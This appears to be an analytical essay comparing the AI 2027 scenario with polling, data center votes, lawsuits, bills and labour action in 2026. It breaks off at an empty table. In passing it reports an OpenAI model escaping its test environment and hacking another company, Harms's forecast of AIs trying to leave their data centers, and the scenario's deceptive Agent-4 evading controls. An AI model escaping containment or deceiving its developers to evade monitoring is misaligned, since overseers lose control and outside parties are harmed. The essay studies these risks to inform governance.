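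After the deal, the public's main role is to vote for its share of the wealth. Alexander says the electorate responds to the loss of most white-collar jobs by creating a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. By 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have paid work. Kokotajlo expects new ideologies and political factions to replace the old ones, so he doesn't think people will simply collect the money and lose interest in politics. But he also worries that people who lose their jobs will lose political power too, because governments have less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed".

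Outside the scenario, Kokotajlo has become somewhat more hopeful about politics. He told 80,000 Hours that governance was going better than he had expected a year or two earlier, after previously saying the opposite. His main evidence was the Trump administration's fights with Anthropic, which showed that the leading AI company had not captured the government as OpenBrain does in the scenario. He also said that the public was gradually taking AI more seriously and that members of Congress were talking about the risk of losing control of it. He called all of these changes slight.

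Kokotajlo does not plan to organize that public himself. When the reader who had challenged him about dates suggested that he start an advocacy group, he answered that his skill was predicting the future and that other people would probably do advocacy better. But since releasing *AI 2040*, his team has paid more attention to American law. The AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August 2026, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Voters would find it easier to influence a bill in Congress than negotiations with China.

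## Does public opposition turn into political pressure?

Nearly every month, the polling firm Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words. The most testable claim *AI 2027* makes about the public is its forecast that only 4 percent would name AI in 2027.

The team stood by this number when Philip of AI Explained predicted more discontent. It expected secrecy, and it thought the Gallup figure was hard to raise even for problems that many people worry about. Only 1 percent of Americans had named climate change the month before, and the team doubted that a hacking AI would concern more than four times as many.

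Gallup's question measures salience, which is how important people consider an issue compared with other issues, rather than their opinion of it. Most people in a country can dislike something even if hardly anyone considers it the country's biggest problem.

### From 4 percent to 20 percent

The forecast seems to conflict with the scenario, in which 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem after the leak in October 2027. According to a footnote to the slowdown ending in *AI 2027*, this puts AI at the top of Gallup's list for the first time. The team's answer to Philip doesn't mention the 20 percent.

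The 4 percent is consistent with the 20 percent only if it describes the months before the leak, when the public doesn't yet know what the best AIs can do. It can't be an average for the whole year. If AI stayed at 20 percent in October, November and December, those three months alone would bring the yearly average to 5 percent, even if nobody named AI from January to September. On this reading, the team is forecasting little concern before the leak and a great deal after it.

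So far, there has been even less concern than that. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone from July 1 to 19, and less than half a percent, or fewer than six people, gave an answer it classed as "Advancement of computers/technology". By the autumn, that category was at 1 percent in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table, the same as the environment, and AI still had no category of its own.

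These percentages for the first seven months of 2026 show how much the answers can move:

| Answer | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, poor leadership | 32 | 29 | 28 | 28 | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| Immigration | 10 | 20 | 14 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| Cost of living, inflation | 11 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 |
| War in the Middle East | 1 | <0.5 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
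| Unemployment, jobs | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Environment | <0.5 | 1 | <0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Computers, technology | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 | 1 | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 |

The team was right that a slow problem like climate change barely registers in the poll, but wrong if it meant that nothing changes the poll's results. The share of respondents naming immigration doubled in a month, and the share naming war in the Middle East rose from almost nothing to 8 percent in two months.

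A rise from 4 to 20 percent would still be larger than either. AI would also have to hold people's attention for longer. In the slowdown ending, it is still the first thing on voters' minds in March 2028, five months after the leak, whereas immigration lost more than half of its 20 percent between February and May. Even 20 percent would not have topped the list in any of these months, because at least 26 percent named the government or poor leadership in each of them. People furious with the White House over a rogue AI might well give that answer too, and then the poll would understate their anger about AI.

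Other forecasters have expected a large rise. In 2025, users of Metaculus, a site that pools predictions, estimated that the figure would be 19.3 percent in January 2028, close to the scenario's number after the leak (*What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*, 2025). In 2026 their estimate had fallen to 11.7 percent, and one reason listed for a low number was that all technology issues together had stayed under half a percent for three years. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations has predicted that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election, though he concedes it was a "total nonfactor" in 2024.

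### The critic who expected less

In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms wrote that he thought *AI 2027* expected too much of the public. The piece is part of a series of members' own opinions published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. Harms fully agreed with the scenario's account of late 2026, including the protest by 10,000 people, but he disagreed about 2027. He predicted that by that summer most people would have found a clever excuse for believing either that AI would never be any good or that it wouldn't change anything.

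He expected the leak to have little effect for similar reasons. Serious people would call the *New York Times* story hyperbolic, the company's PR department would play it down, and something else President Trump had done would fill the news. Harms took the scenario's 20 percent to mean that "the vast majority of people still aren't taking it seriously".

This misreads what Gallup asks. In July 2026 only 11 percent named the cost of living, but it would be odd to conclude that the other 89 percent didn't take prices seriously. An issue that 20 percent of Americans name without prompting is one of the biggest in the country.

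Harms has a better argument about how opinions change. He thinks people rarely change their views much unless something big happens, and that even the release of ChatGPT convinced most of them only that AI was probably important. He also predicted that AIs would try to escape from their data centers in 2027 and that almost nobody except alignment researchers would care. An OpenAI model did break out of its test environment and hack another company in 2026, and Gallup's technology category was still at 1 percent that autumn. This is some evidence for Harms and *AI 2027*, and against Philip, who had expected exactly this kind of AI to upset people. But it was one incident, and a hack that shut down a hospital or emptied bank accounts would be a much better test.

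Harms's prediction that AI companies would be more popular than OpenBrain looks weaker. Polls from 2026 give it little support, though they mostly asked about AI rather than particular companies. Gallup (2026) found in its annual survey with Bentley University that Americans' attitudes toward AI had worsened after improving for two years. Young adults had become more skeptical about its overall impact, its effect on jobs and how businesses use it. This is consistent with the scenario's depiction of young people befriending AIs, since someone can like a chatbot and distrust the industry that made it.

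### What people say when pollsters ask about AI

The real public of late 2026 has stronger opinions about AI than the public in *AI 2027* at the same date. In the scenario, people have just decided that AI is "the next big thing" and are arguing about whether it is bigger than smartphones. By May 2027, the word "superintelligence" has entered its public discussion.

By November 2026, Blue Rose Research had surveyed slightly more than 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults, about the futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 65 percent opposed a world without work and 20 percent welcomed one. Sixty-eight percent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 59 percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 45 percent wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist. Fifty-eight percent said they would push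 a button to stop AI from advancing.

Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting what the industry would call AI gone right. If so, the race ending of *AI 2027* may make people "happy to be replaced" too soon. But the scenario's workers are content after receiving a luxurious income, and people often feel differently about a change after living with it for a year. The survey also found 72 percent opposed to legal rights for AI. Harms had thought that by September 2027 many people might want AIs to be freed and given rights. For that to happen, many Americans would have to change their minds.

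The scenario is close to the truth on jobs. Saad (2026) reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27 percent of workers worried in September that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up from 20 percent a year earlier. Worry rose this fast before any mass unemployment. Yet no more than 3 percent of Americans named unemployment as the country's biggest problem in any month from January to July.

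### Afraid of extinction, voting on prices

The gap between voters' fear of AI and the priority they give it as an issue is widest for the most extreme fear, human extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted by the magazine The Argument from May 29 to June 3. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6 percent listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not list AI.

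By these numbers, only about 2 percent of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues. That is about one in 14 of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else (4 of the remaining 73 percent). Allowing for rounding, people who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading issue.

One explanation is that people can express concern about AI in a poll without giving anything up. Someone who has never thought about superintelligence can say that extinction is likely, or imagine pushing a button. Naming a top issue requires them to choose between AI and other concerns, such as the price of groceries. Gallup's question relaxes this constraint by letting people give several answers (July's added up to 133 percent), but most people still don't mention AI.

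Gallup's categories probably hide some of the concern as well, because people who are unhappy about AI may give answers that aren't counted under technology. A woman who blames a data center for her electricity bill may say "the cost of living", a programmer who blames AI because he can't find work may say "jobs", and someone who thinks the President has sold out to technology companies may say "poor leadership".

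Some people may also see no way to act on their opposition. If both candidates for a Senate seat have similar positions on AI, even a voter who is terrified of it can't use the issue to choose between them. The parties' agreement keeps the issue's salience low, which in turn gives them little reason to take different positions.

Public opposition could quickly become political pressure in a close election. If 4 percent of voters cared enough about AI to switch from one major candidate to the other, the margin would move by 8 points, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. Even a bloc the size of the team's 4 percent forecast could therefore decide many races if its members agreed with one another and the candidates differed. But they might disagree, as voters do in the slowdown ending.

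AI did not have that effect nationally in the November 2026 midterms. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities in Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). An Associated Press-NORC survey, described in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. Yet in the same election, all but one of the data center measures Merchant counted went against the industry.

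These results are compatible because a ballot measure separates one issue from all the others. A voter who cares mostly about prices can choose a candidate on prices and then vote against the data center further down the ballot. Opposition to AI affects people's choice of candidate only if they care about it more than almost anything else, but even weak opposition counts in a referendum. An organized minority still has to get the question onto the ballot, but the majority only has to vote.

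### Ten thousand people in Washington

Street protest has been a much smaller part of the opposition. PauseAI's London march in February 2026, the largest yet by its own account, drew just over 300 people. *AI 2027* forecasts a protest more than 30 times as large in Washington at the end of that year, and Harms wrote "full agreement" beside that part of the scenario.

The number of protesters in Washington might not be the best measure of such a movement. Protesters go to the capital to influence the federal government, and in the scenario the government barely notices them. *AI 2027* treats the protests as background. A footnote about 2027 mentions anti-AI protests again, by people worried about their jobs, in a list of news that would once have sounded like science fiction, along with people falling in love with AIs.

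Public anger may also fail to reach the people who build AI. Teslo describes an interview in which an Anthropic researcher said that people should be angry at him and everyone else developing AI. He didn't expect that anger to affect him much: "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people."

### Opposition with an address

A data center needs land, water and electricity in a particular place, and usually the consent of local officials. Gallup found in May 2026 that about seven in ten Americans opposed having one in their area. Another poll put the figure at 72 percent that autumn, according to EconoTimes. This isn't much higher than the 58 percent who would push the button, but opponents of a data center can take their objections to officials at a council meeting.

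National polls are bad at detecting concentrated local opposition. If 2 percent of Americans lived near a proposed data center and all of them called it the country's most important problem, Gallup would record 2 percent, even though the issue could decide every local election in those towns. Many of the people Sun met were also angrier at their own officials than at AI.

*AI 2027* seems to overlook local opposition to data centers. OpenBrain's data centers spread across the country in late 2025, and the scenario describes their cost, cables and power supply without mentioning any objections from people living nearby. The public in the scenario objects to AI as a threat to jobs and later as a danger to everyone. In reality, data centers gave people something to vote against well before either threat had become a crisis.

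Local opposition also reached state governments. In July 2026, New York paused data center construction for one year. A statewide pause is harder to get around than a town's refusal, because a company can't just move to the next county. It can still move to another state, so we can use the number of blocked projects to judge how strong local opposition is, but not how much computing power the industry has lost.

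### How much computing power opposition can remove

The effect of public opposition on an intelligence explosion depends on how much less capacity exists on a given date than would have existed without the opposition. A canceled project reduces capacity by its full size only if nobody builds a replacement, and a delayed project reduces it until the project opens.

If construction takes at least two years, as Sun assumes, a project that was about to break ground in New York in July 2026 would have opened in July 2028 at the earliest. The pause therefore removes no capacity before then, unless it also stopped sites already under construction. The November ballot measures affect capacity from late 2028, so they could matter if AI research takes off in 2029 or 2030.

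The amounts would also have to be large. *AI 2027* has American AI using 33 gigawatts of power in 2026, about 2.5 percent of the country's generating capacity, with 6 gigawatts going to OpenBrain. In the scenario, the world's AI computing power roughly doubles in a year. At that rate, an industry that loses a share of its planned capacity needs only a short time to catch up:

| Share of capacity lost | Roughly, in the scenario's 2026 | Delay if capacity doubles yearly |
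|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 gigawatt | 2 weeks |
| 10% | 3 gigawatts | 8 weeks |
| 29% | 10 gigawatts | 6 months |
| 50% | 17 gigawatts | 1 year |

Suppose opponents blocked 3 gigawatts of capacity and companies built 2 of them in places with less opposition. The lasting loss of 1 gigawatt would set the industry back about two weeks. A six-month delay would require keeping nearly a third of American capacity from being built anywhere. Dozens of local victories could fall well short of that, though a few large states acting together might not.

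A company could also protect its research from a shortage of computing power. In June 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain uses 6 percent of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and another 25 percent for experiments. If it lost a quarter of its total, it could keep both at full strength by cutting the share it uses for customers, training and generating data. The training cuts would eventually hurt, but customers would probably notice the shortage first.

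The government could make up for an even bigger loss. In August 2027 the White House draws up a plan to take data centers from the trailing AI companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent. If public opposition had already cut everyone's computing power in half, the transfer would leave OpenBrain with 25 percent of the original world total, still more than the 20 percent it started with.

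These calculations may understate the public's influence. By September, OpenBrain has so many AI researchers that it is "heavily bottlenecked on compute to run experiments". Three hundred thousand copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people, yet they speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold. The company has too few chips to test its ideas, so every data center that doesn't get built slows it down. Opposition that seems trivial while humans do the research could matter more once AIs take over the research.

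Even so, voting against a data center is an imprecise way to influence AI research. It limits the chips used to serve customers as much as those used to run experiments, and it doesn't reveal what a company is doing with the chips it already has. Towns don't get to vote on whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4, so voters who want a say in that decision would need a law, a lawsuit or a strike.

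### What to look for in 2027

The Gallup forecast can settle part of the argument. In a sample of 1,200, a reading of 4 percent would represent about 48 people, with a margin of error of about a point and a half either way. Averaging nine monthly polls would reduce that margin to about half a point. If between 3 and 5 percent of Americans named AI or technology from January to September, the team would have been right. A figure of 10 percent or more, without a leak as dramatic as the scenario's, would support Philip's view. If the figure stayed near 1 percent even after the public learned of AIs more dangerous than those of 2026, Harms's view of the public would have been the most accurate.

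The last two results would mean less if no intelligence explosion had begun, because a public that ignores ordinary progress in AI might still react strongly if a company made a year of progress in a month. The *AI 2027* team recognized this problem when it invited skeptics to bet against it in 2025. Most of the offers depended mainly on whether an explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028, so the team asked for bets about what would happen if one did. The Gallup poll would suit such a bet well.

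Widespread opposition wouldn't by itself refute the scenario's portrayal of a passive public, because the race ending already includes a backlash. Critics need to show that opposition changed a decision. The clearest example would be a company that postponed a large training run because voters had denied it sites or power that it couldn't get elsewhere within a few months. If American computing power kept doubling while towns kept voting against new sites, opposition would have put pressure on local officials but not on AI research.

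## Can courts, legislatures and unions act in time?

In *AI 2027*, the company OpenBrain has a superhuman coder by March 2027 and a superintelligence by December. A superhuman coder is an AI that does all the coding in AI research as well as the best human, but faster and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. A superintelligence is much better than the best human at every intellectual task. A court, legislature or union that began work when the superhuman coder arrived would have nine months before the superintelligence arrived.

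The public has less time than that. It first hears of Agent-4 when the memo leaks in October, and December is probably the last month in which humans could still keep control. That leaves about two months, and the Oversight Committee votes on Agent-4 before the end of October.

AI 2027 dismisses Congress and the courts as too slow, and recent cases show roughly how slow they are. But even if they acted quickly, it wouldn't be enough if the resulting rule covered only the products OpenBrain may sell and not its research on Agent-4.

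| Case | Time taken | Result | Did it reach internal AI research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon, emergency order (March 2026) | Under a month | Judge blocked a government blacklisting | No |
| Same suit, ruling on legality (August 2026) | About 5 months | Judge found the blacklisting unlawful | No |
| Authors' copyright suit against Anthropic (August 2024 to September 2025) | 13 months | $1.5 billion settlement | Partly: past collection of training data |
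| Florida's motion against OpenAI (September 2026) | No order by early December, as far as is known | None yet | It would |
| Federal Trade Commission study of AI partnerships (January 2024 to January 2025) | 12 months | A report | No |
| White House accord with AI companies (September to December 2026) | 3 months to the first deadline | Outside safety auditors, nonbinding | Possibly |
| Take It Down Act (January 2025 to May 2026) | 16 months | Platforms must remove intimate deepfakes | No |
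| California's SB 53 (January 2025 to January 2026) | 12 months | Safety reports to the state | Yes, but only through reporting |
| SAFE AI Act (draft, December 2026) | 18 months after passage for most measures | None yet | It would |
| Video game actors' strike (July 2024 to July 2025) | 12 months | Consent rules for digital replicas | No |
| OpenAI employees' revolt (November 2023) | 5 days | CEO reinstated | Yes, through who runs the company |

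### Injunctions and trials

A plaintiff who wants a federal judge to act quickly can ask for a preliminary injunction, which binds the other side until the case ends. The judge considers whether the plaintiff will probably win, whether it would suffer harm in the meantime that money couldn't repair, how much the order would hurt the other side, and where the public interest lies. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or two. If the judge issues it without hearing from the other side, it normally expires after 14 days, though the judge can extend it.

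Courts can issue an emergency order much faster than a full ruling, as Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon shows. In early 2026 the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk", which threatened to shut it out of defense work. Anthropic sued in March and won a preliminary injunction that month. The judge in Northern California didn't rule on whether the label was lawful until late August, and then called it "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026).

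On the scenario's timeline, the March order would have come in time, but the August ruling would have been too late. The case also supports the scenario's claim that courts defer to the President. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a month after the California ruling, a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models. And Anthropic was asking judges to restrain the government, whereas the public in *AI 2027* would need them to restrain a company that the government supports, despite officials' warnings that any halt would give China the lead.

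Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has already asked a judge for that kind of order. On September 28, 2026, he filed a motion against OpenAI in a state court in Highlands County (WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) names the court). He asked the judge to stop the company from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. According to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026), he argued that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology.

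Uthmeier used OpenAI's own safety warnings as evidence, and the company replied that it had paused training its most capable models the week before (Downing (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*). The motion therefore can't have caused the pause, though the larger lawsuit might have contributed to it. Still, a year before the leak in *AI 2027*, a state official with the power to sue was already asking a court to control what a company trains. The scenario includes no such official, and no voluntary pause before the committee's vote.

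In November, four nonprofits went further and sued five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to freeze frontier AI development, according to *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026). Lawyers were already skeptical of such suits, as the headline of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* shows. In federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, and a risk of catastrophe that everyone shares does not fit that rule well. A state attorney general has an easier path because consumer protection laws usually let a state sue on behalf of its residents.

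The leaked memo in *AI 2027* would help either kind of plaintiff, because it would be written evidence from the company's own researchers. If an attorney general filed within a week of the leak and the judge moved as fast as the one in Anthropic's case, an injunction could arrive in early November. OpenBrain would appeal, and a higher court could suspend the order while it considered the appeal. The company would also keep working until the judge ruled. In September it makes a year of algorithmic progress every week, so at that pace it would do the equivalent of three years of ordinary research during a three-week wait.

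A lawsuit that follows the normal course is too slow even if it succeeds. Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for downloading pirated books. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training AI on lawfully purchased books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic faced a December trial and potential damages of many billions of dollars. In September it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files.

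The settlement did address conduct inside the company, since it concerned how Anthropic had gathered training data. But Anthropic kept its models and could keep training new ones. A company that expected to reach superintelligence within a year might regard even a much larger payment as a cost of getting there.

### Regulators and the White House

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, ordered Anthropic, OpenAI and three of their big investors to hand over information about their partnerships. The FTC obtained confidential details that few outsiders could have got about deals that exchange investment for computing power. But its staff didn't publish a report until January 2025, and the report didn't require the companies to change anything.

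The White House moved faster by making agreements with AI companies. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking them to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). A second order followed on September 29, along with an industry accord. Announcing both, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

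On December 3, the chairs of the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

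The auditors are due about three months after the accord, which would fit within the scenario's nine months but not within the two months that follow the leak. The June order has a more basic weakness because, like OpenBrain's promise to Britain's AI safety institute, it doesn't cover a model that a company never releases. Outside auditors could do better if the companies let them examine models in internal use, but a company that refused would be breaking a promise rather than a law.

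*AI 2027* was right that the executive branch, working directly with the companies, would act faster than the rest of the federal government. In the scenario, it sets up the Oversight Committee in the same month as the leak. The main difference in 2026 was that the real White House asked for outside checks before a crisis on that scale. Public alarm may have helped. Two weeks before the accord, Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, described Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

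### Eighteen months after passage

Other senators also had proposals. John Kennedy had a bill for an AI "kill switch" and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, but none of these measures had a timetable for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, including one that would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and submit to outside audits. None of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

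By early December, members of Congress had put forward three more substantial proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

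Among the proposals, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would do the most to address an intelligence explosion. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal use and release. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation could limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the act could in effect ban fully automated AI research, which OpenBrain is doing by the summer of 2027.

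Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If it were enacted on the first day of the new congressional session in January 2027, these measures would start in July 2028, seven months after superintelligence arrives in *AI 2027*. The bill would have had to become law by June 2026 for them to be in force when superintelligence arrives in December 2027, or by September 2025 for them to be in force when the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

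Congress could shorten the delay, and one part of the bill would take effect almost at once, giving the Commerce Secretary the power to issue emergency orders halting dangerous AI. That power could matter a great deal in October 2027. But the Secretary works for the President, who sides with OpenBrain in the race ending, so the only part of the law quick enough to help depends on the branch of government that already had the most influence. Voters could demand that the Secretary use the power, but the administration would still decide whether to do so.

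The current Congress also ends in early January, and bills that haven't passed expire with it. Sponsors will have to introduce them again.

Congress can pass an AI law quickly when almost nobody opposes it. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones. It was introduced in the Senate in January 2025, passed the House by 409 votes to 2, and was signed by the President in May. Platforms then had another year to set up their removal systems. Much of the delay in a law of this kind comes after it passes, when an agency has to hire people and write rules.

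### A state law that covers Agent-4

California got further than Congress. Its SB 53, introduced in January 2025, became law that September and took effect in January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill in 2024, so the two attempts together took nearly two years. New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025, and its requirements are due to begin in January 2027. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain decides that same month not to release Agent-2 publicly.

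SB 53 applies to internal AI use as well as to products. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of those internal risks. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around the company's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

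This comes close to describing Agent-4. OpenBrain's employees work in San Francisco, and under the California law the company might have to tell the state about its researchers' findings before the memo leaks. OpenBrain's lawyers could argue that the evidence was circumstantial, as executives do in the scenario, but the law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities.

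The state would then know about Agent-4, but the public might not, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests. The agency that receives them could not order OpenBrain to stop. California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, which is small for a company spending $40 billion a year on computing power. A report would be most useful as grounds for a lawsuit or an emergency order from someone with more authority.

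*AI 2027* mentions one threat to such laws in a footnote, which lists preempting state legislation among the favors the White House could do for OpenBrain. If the federal government overrode California's law in 2027, perhaps nobody outside the company and the executive branch would have a right to hear about Agent-4. The three congressional proposals of December 2026 would leave that right in place.

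### What unions can stop

Union contracts have changed how employers use AI, mostly in industries that buy the technology. Video game actors in SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, went on strike in July 2024, largely over AI. They suspended the strike in June 2025 and approved a new contract in July. Companies now need a performer's consent to make a digital replica and must disclose how they use it. Performers can withdraw consent for new material during a strike. Bargaining had begun in 2022, so the actors waited almost three years for these terms.

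Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts got results sooner because they could close the ports. They struck for three days in October 2024 and returned to work with a tentative deal on wages. In February 2025, less than five months after the strike began, they ratified a six-year contract that also limits automation, though they had been fighting over automation for decades.

*AI 2027* could have included union victories such as consent rules for actors and job guarantees at ports. Its workers would then be less passive than they are in the scenario, where they receive whatever officials decide to give them. These contracts would also make it harder for an AI-run economy to replace people as smoothly as it does in the scenario's 2028. But actors and dockworkers could not slow OpenBrain's research by striking.

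Unions with members closer to the industry might have more leverage. Electricians build data centers and power workers keep them running. A strike at a few large sites could cut into a company's computing power within days, which neither an election nor a lawsuit is likely to do. But construction unions have generally welcomed data centers because they provide well-paid jobs. Their members would have to give up wages for a public benefit if they went on strike to stop an intelligence explosion, and a judge could quickly order them back to work if their contract forbade the strike.

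### The people who could walk out

AI researchers have much more direct leverage, and have used it. OpenBrain's employees are the only protesters in *AI 2027* who get an immediate result: the White House drops the idea of replacing the CEO. This closely resembles what happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board fired chief executive Sam Altman on a Friday. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and by the following Wednesday he had his job back.

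No court or legislature in the table came close to that speed. The threat worked because OpenAI would have been worth very little without its staff. But employees who can act in time don't necessarily want what the public wants. OpenAI's staff used their power to restore a leader whom the board had removed, and many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale. In the scenario, too, the protests protect a CEO who wants to keep using Agent-4.

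They would also lose most of this leverage during an intelligence explosion. In the scenario, new security rules in May 2027 lead OpenBrain to sideline or dismiss some employees, including people sympathetic to AI safety, for fear that they might become whistleblowers. Losing these employees is "only somewhat costly" because AIs do so much of the work. By June, most of the remaining researchers can't contribute anything useful.

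In the scenario, removing every human researcher that month would slow OpenBrain's research by 50 percent. OpenBrain is then making algorithmic progress at ten times the normal rate, so a strike by its whole research staff would cut that to five times. That is still faster than in March, when the superhuman coder had just arrived and the rate was four times normal.

This makes the October protests hard to explain. By then Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research, and its copies do nearly all of it. The White House might still fear more leaks or need people who understand how the company works, but *AI 2027* doesn't give a reason. If employees are too important for the White House to provoke in October, they might also have been able to demand a halt to Agent-4. Otherwise, the administration had little reason to give in about the CEO.

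Researchers who want to slow AI by striking would therefore have to strike early. In the first months of 2027, each OpenBrain researcher manages a team of AIs, and the company can't yet replace its researchers. Refusing to automate the remaining work would set the company back most at that point. But the strongest evidence against the AI would not have appeared yet, so colleagues would be hardest to persuade.

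### The forecast of November 2026

All of these institutions would have less time to act under the AI Futures Project's latest forecast. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The next update, in August, made only a slight change (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

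A much larger one came three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human team without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman AI researcher only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

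Their main evidence is a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which put the real speedup five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their own model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

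METR's estimate ranges widely, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and the forecasters published quickly and warned of possible errors. They get July or September 2027 by extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment, and mid-2028 by extending employees' reports of their own productivity gains, though such reports may be too optimistic. Even so, the SAFE AI Act's 18 months would be too long under nearly all of these estimates.

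If they are right, the laws already in force will matter most. California's reporting rules would apply from the start, and attorneys general could already seek injunctions. The White House accord would apply to the extent that companies kept their word. Human researchers would lose their leverage once there was a superhuman AI researcher, since by definition a company would prefer the AI to all of them. Employees who plan to threaten a walkout may have only a few months left to do so.

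The update also shows how difficult it is to base a law on a forecast date. Forecasts moved by about a year in the three months after August, so a legislator who had used the previous forecast to justify a long preparation period would have run out of time before the bill passed. A law could avoid this by giving an agency its powers immediately and tying their use to a measured event, such as a company's AI doing more than a certain share of the company's research.

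The forecasters don't treat the outcome as settled. Their prediction assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or pace AI development. They would like an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterward. The argument that AI will advance too fast for institutions to respond doesn't rule out such a pause.

### If progress is five times slower

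*AI 2027* says the transition it describes could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower. If the timetable stretches or shrinks in proportion, the time available for politics changes enormously:

| Pace | Superhuman coder to superintelligence | Leak to loss of control | What could be finished in the longer period |
|---|---|---|---|
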